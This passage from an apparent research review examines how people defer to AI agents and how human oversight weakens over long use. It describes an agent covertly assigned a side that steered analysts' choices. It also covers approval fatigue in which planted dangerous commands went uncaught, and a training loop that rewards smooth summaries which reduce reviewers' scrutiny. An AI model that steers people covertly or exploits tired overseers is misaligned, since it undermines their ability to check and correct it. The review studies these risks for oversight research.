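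- whether to compare farms by adjusting their levels of productivity or by difference-in-differences, which compares changes over time
- whether to assess all member farms or only those enrolled in the program
- whether to weight farms equally or by production.

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favor for each of these choices and for the final recommendation. The participants didn't know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its assigned option, never to falsify data, and to switch if the data clearly favored the other option.

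On the four analytical choices, participants chose the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. They were therefore 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favored it than when it favored the alternative. When the agent disagreed with participants who had already taken a side, they switched 60% of the time. Disagreement raised the switching rate by 53 percentage points, which implies that only about 7% switched when the agent agreed.

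The agent's direct push on the final recommendation had a smaller effect, 17 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.069), though there was less need for a push by then. In an exploratory analysis, predicting the recommendation from the coin flips for the earlier choices was right 82% of the time, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Someone who follows an agent's lead on what to measure and which farms to count may reach its conclusion without further persuasion.

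Participants mostly remembered their choices accurately, and over half considered the recommendation more theirs than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. There are only so many reasons to prefer difference-in-differences, so some overlap is likely, and a person asked why she chose it will naturally give a statistical reason rather than say who suggested it. Participants may therefore have been aware of the agent's influence, but their explanations are nearly useless for detecting it. The Transmitter describes a similar result from long before AI agents, in which experienced real-estate agents let a listed price sway their valuations as much as students did but largely denied it.

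凤凰网's *AI悄悄"带偏"专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, adds that research experience, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. The trial had only 50 people, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so their behavior varied too little for any trait to explain much.

Herdağdelen and colleagues point out that the usual definitions of over- and under-reliance don't fit here, because the agent's recommendations were neither right nor wrong.

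Comparing participants with a rational decision-maker doesn't help either. If two options are equally good as far as anyone can know, a rational decision-maker has the same expected payoff whether she follows the agent always, never or at random. In Guo and colleagues' formulas, Δ is the most anyone can gain by choosing well between the person's and the AI's recommendations. Here Δ is zero, so reliance loss and discrimination loss both become zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

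Deferring may even have been sensible. In the same Chinese report, 55% of analyses done without the agent had serious flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and the median time fell from 90 minutes to 65 with the agent. A busy analyst who finds the agent competent and both options acceptable has little reason to object.

Any harm would appear when many analysts do this. Suppose analysts working alone would split evenly on each of the four choices. Two of them would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If both use agents with the same preferences and follow them 86% of the time on each choice, that rises to about 33%. A reader who sees two matching analyses would take the match as confirmation, though much of the agreement comes from the agents' shared preferences.

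That calculation assumes that agents share preferences, and apparently they do. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial, says that an agent with no assigned side chose the same five options in 91% of runs. But an agent that hasn't been told to argue may persuade people less. The researchers list this as a limitation, along with the single task and synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but were new to the subject, and almost a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started.

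Shared preferences could also do some good. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) draws on a project in which many research teams studied whether immigration reduces support for social policy. A reanalysis of that project found that the researchers' prior beliefs were a major reason their results differed. But the average estimates of two AI coding agents did not detectably shift when their instructions included an anti-immigration belief. An analyst who defers to such an agent may be replacing her own bias with the agent's default.

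Researchers can use each person's own values as a rough standard for judging how that person weighs advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes a study that builds three AI advisors from each participant's values. One matches both the decision those values favor and the reasons behind it, one matches only the decision, and one matches only the reasons. Preferring a given advisor can then be a mistake for one participant but not for another. This approach requires people to have a view already. In Anthropic's trial, the agent stated its side before the participant did in 77% of decisions, and the researchers suspect that many participants had no opinion yet.

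Much of the statistical machinery works only if the right answer eventually becomes known. Prediction sets, routers and multicalibrated figures all need past cases with recorded answers. A regret bound needs one action to be better than another, and the usual equations for trust need successes and failures. Trust can still settle without them, because a stability proof doesn't require the evidence that trust is based on to be good. According to KIberblick, participants who always followed the agent's side were just as confident in their recommendations as everyone else.

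## How attention, skill and reliance change over long use

Most of the experiments described so far lasted a few hours at most, but Claude Code users average 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. Most models of shared control assume that a person is as attentive and skilled after a year of such use as on the first day. Researchers studying chemical plants and cockpits challenged that assumption decades before AI agents existed.

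### The operator who is out of practice

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that once a machine runs a process, people still have to watch it and take over when it fails, and that good automation makes both jobs harder.

Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A once-experienced operator who now only monitors the machine may perform like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than usual, and the operator has no up-to-date picture of the plant. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

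Operators also find it hard to keep watching an automated system. Bainbridge cites vigilance research from 1950, in which even highly motivated people couldn't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it. An alarm can monitor the system, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

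Bainbridge suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. Operators of the most reliable systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice. She also worried that the next generation of operators would not learn the process by controlling it manually, as those of her day had.

Her argument implies that people will lose skill and attention, but not how much or how fast. Researchers need data from systems in daily use to measure that.

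### Drivers who stop watching

Partial automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, published in 2026 by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), covers two crashes involving Ford's BlueCruise system. According to the NTSB chair, one car hit a stationary Honda in San Antonio in February 2024, and another hit a stationary Hyundai in Philadelphia eight days later.

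CNN (2026) reported that neither the drivers nor the automation braked or tried to steer away in the two crashes. The system meant to detect distracted drivers missed glances away from the road. The NTSB found that overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes. One of the drivers was intoxicated and using a phone, so that crash is weak evidence of how automation affects a sober driver.

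Naturalistic studies record ordinary trips over weeks or months, so they can measure how often drivers look away with the automation on and off. Crash investigations can't show how common this is, because they only cover trips that ended in a crash. But drivers in naturalistic studies choose when to switch the automation on, and they may choose easy roads where looking away is less dangerous.

Experience also gives drivers little reason to keep watching. Suppose a system misses a stationary car once in 5,000 hours. A driver who uses it for an hour a day would see this about once in 14 years. Until then, every trip raises her trust, and she is right to believe that the system almost never fails. She still has to watch the road, because a single failure could kill someone. If she stops watching, she is relying on the system too much, even though her trust in it is well calibrated.

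### Doctors on days without AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined whether doctors get worse at unaided work after using AI. Four Polish clinics had introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not on others. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after.

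The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI was introduced, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they performed without AI. The drop had a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points and remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

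But Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, within weeks of the AI's arrival. The clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Perhaps the doctors were rushing. Zhou (2025) points out in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study didn't record how long they spent looking.

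The examinations done with AI also cast doubt on Budzyń and colleagues' suggestion that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when they had no AI to help them. A randomized trial had found that this AI raises detection by about a fifth, so doctors as good as before should have reached about 34% with it, but they reached 25.3%. Detection was about a quarter lower than expected with AI and about a fifth lower without it. If doctors had slackened only when the AI was off, detection with AI should have been closer to the expected rate. A general loss of skill could explain both shortfalls, but so could different patients or a heavier workload.

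*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after a period with AI. The study measured how often each group found a polyp of at least 5 mm across 5,013 examinations.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
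| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its starting rate, though the uncertainty is wide. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with anything from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish result may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped and may have recovered. It is also possible that doctors get worse only at detecting small growths. The Norwegian study didn't count polyps under 5 mm, and in Poland the number of advanced adenomas found per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after). Since the AI didn't help the experienced Norwegians, they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

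Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which doctors' unaided detection didn't decline after AI was introduced. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring, but doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later performance. This doesn't support Bainbridge's worry about the next generation, though the study included only six doctors.

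*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. Other things also changed in those months, so the study is weak evidence for a general claim that AI makes doctors worse.

### Programmers who stop approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users by experience, at a time when the agent still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (the period from when the agent starts working to when it stops), compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions.

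Anthropic believes that people move from approving each step of an AI agent's work to watching it and intervening when necessary. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Claude graded that success, but if its grades are accurate, the staff had good reason to intervene less.

The same curves could arise without any user changing their behavior or coming to trust the agent more. Suppose a fifth of new users auto-approve 40% of their sessions from the start, and the rest auto-approve 15%. New users then average 20%. If only the first group keeps using the tool for 750 sessions, experienced users will average 40%.

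The rise in interruptions is also ambiguous. People who approve each step can refuse a bad command at the prompt, but those who use automatic approval have to interrupt the agent to stop it, so interruptions can increase even if people are no more watchful. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Many interruptions also have little to do with oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing context or corrections, but 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help.

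Other figures fit approval fatigue better. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, people caught fewer of these commands the more prompts they had already seen. Anthropic reported in the same article that by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point bypassed the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

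Like Anthropic, Perplexity and Google DeepMind are concerned about approval fatigue. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Perplexity calls it a core vulnerability and that Google DeepMind expects attackers to induce it deliberately.

A programmer who manually approves fewer of an agent's actions may have learned that the agent is reliable, may have switched to interrupting it, or may have stopped paying attention. Usage data can't separate these explanations. Planting dangerous commands in the same users' tenth and 750th sessions would do much more to separate them. Anthropic's test measured the decline within a single session, and that decline could disappear after a night's sleep.

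### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". A user has to do her own job while judging the agent's plans, tools and side effects, which the agent produces faster than she can read. She falls back on shortcuts, such as assuming that the agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. As she delegates more, she practises less and finds it harder to notice when a shortcut fails.

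Mitchell and colleagues also describe how training could further reduce an overseer's scrutiny of an agent. Developers often train and evaluate agents using people's feedback, which can include approvals. A tired overseer tends to approve whatever reads smoothly. If developers treat her approvals as a sign of good work, training will favor confident, simplified summaries that are easy to skim, and overseers will tend to check these even less carefully. Mitchell and colleagues call this a potential feedback loop, which can arise without anyone intending it, but they don't measure it.

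Their case draws on automation research, programmers' accounts of their own fading attention, and early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this evidence comes from following the same people over months as they oversee AI agents. The colonoscopy studies come closer, but their results conflict.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent asks them to authorize actions in the middle of a long plan. They also argue that agents are improving too fast for people to keep up. These are reasons why adapting might be difficult, but they don't show that people are failing to adapt. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupt more may be adapting.

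Mitchell and colleagues partly agree that better explanations and logs would solve the problem, but point out that reading an explanation takes the same attention that is running out. They also reject the idea that training on human preferences will make oversight unnecessary, because that training depends on the judgment of the people whose attention is in doubt.

Some of their remedies resemble Bainbridge's, such as having people regularly do the work without AI. They also recommend breaks, rotating people between tasks, recording one's own decision before seeing the agent's, and reviewing related changes as a batch.

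Employers could monitor how long people spend on each review, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of surveillance and that people may learn to satisfy the measure instead of reviewing carefully. Planting errors is a more direct test, but as Bainbridge had already pointed out, operators will stop trusting a machine that seems to fail more often. Telling people after each test which error was planted should prevent most of this loss of trust.

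### When attention runs out

In many models, asking the person another question carries a fixed penalty and does no other harm. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) assumes that each question also tires the reviewer, and shows that beyond some point, asking more often makes the outcome less safe. The paper applies its model to scored agent actions and didn't test human reviewers.

Suppose an agent issues 100 commands, ten of them dangerous, and a risk filter ranks eight of the ten among its top 20. A reviewer who sees only those 20 stays alert and catches 80% of the eight dangerous ones, or 6.4 on average. If she has to review all 100, she tires and catches 30% of the ten, or three on average.

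Tiredness can make it rational for a programmer to approve an AI agent's commands without reading them. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous and takes 20 hours to repair. The expected damage is 1.2 minutes per command. A check that takes one minute and catches 90% of dangerous commands saves 1.08 minutes on average, so it is barely worth doing. If the programmer is tired and catches only half, the check saves 0.6 minutes, which is less time than it takes. By her own payoffs, she isn't over-relying on the agent when she approves commands without reading them. Her employer might disagree, especially if customers bear the damage.

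Game models can treat attention as more demanding, but this changes their predictions. In the smart-lock game, if the deduction for overseeing rises from 3 points to 16, the AI must ask at least half the time for overseeing to be worthwhile, up from about 9% of the time.

### When skill depends on reliance

Loss of skill is harder to model because today's reliance affects what the person can do later. Suppose a radiologist works with an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each month, her accuracy moves a tenth of the way toward 90% if she reads the scans herself, or toward 60% if she leaves them to the AI. If she starts at 90% and keeps reading the scans herself, she stays at 90%, so she is right not to follow the AI.

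Suppose a staff shortage forces her to leave every scan to the AI for four months. Her accuracy drops just below 80%, so the AI is slightly more accurate than she is. If she follows whichever is more accurate, she will keep following the AI, and her accuracy will drift toward 60%. From there, she would need 11 months of reading scans herself to get back above 80%.

Both outcomes are stable, and in both she relies on whichever judge is better that month. But the scans are read with 90% accuracy in the first and 80% in the second, where she also can't do the job well if the AI breaks down. These numbers are invented, and the Norwegian study gives some reason to hope that real skills recover faster. The example shows that reliance calibrated each month can still lead to a worse result over a year.

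The reliance benchmark of Guo and colleagues doesn't capture this loss of skill, because it takes the person's current accuracy as given. In the earlier example with 100 disagreements, if the person gets so out of practice that the AI is right in most of the unusual cases too, the appropriate level of reliance rises from 60% to 100%. Always following the AI then counts as appropriate reliance, even if the person lost the skill by following it.

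A router has a similar problem, because its records of the radiologist's accuracy go out of date as she loses practice. Mou and colleagues' router can adjust to such changes, but their method treats them as unrelated to the router's decisions, when the router may be causing them by giving her fewer cases. The router may also send the easy cases to the model, and Bainbridge observed that taking away the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder.

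The router could send the person some cases just for practice. If she is five percentage points less accurate than the model on those cases, giving her an extra tenth of the workload lowers overall accuracy by half a percentage point. But she keeps practising, and the designer gets fresh data on her accuracy.

### Which models can cope

Safety filters and the adaptive lists of Noorani and colleagues are least affected by changes in attention, skill and reliance, because their guarantees don't depend on how the person behaves. But if a filter fails, an operator who is out of practice may no longer be able to take over in time.

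A POMDP can treat attention or skill as another hidden state alongside trust. With seven levels of trust and five of skill, the planner has to track a manageable 35 combinations, but estimating how fast skill fades would take months of data from each kind of user. The planner also has to give enough weight to distant rewards. If it discounts rewards by 1% per decision, a benefit 500 decisions away counts for less than 1% of its value, so the planner will hardly ever hand back work just to keep someone in practice.

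Methods that learn about a person once and keep using that estimate perform worst when the person changes. These include the wheelchair method of Cubuktepe and colleagues, multicalibrated confidence figures, and prediction sets whose size depends on how well people choose from them. Learning algorithms with low regret don't necessarily solve the problem, because doing as well as the best fixed rule isn't enough when the best rule changes with the person.

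Designers could refit all of these methods with new data. But a programmer who has spent a year on automatic approval has made few decisions they could use to estimate how well she would review a command today.
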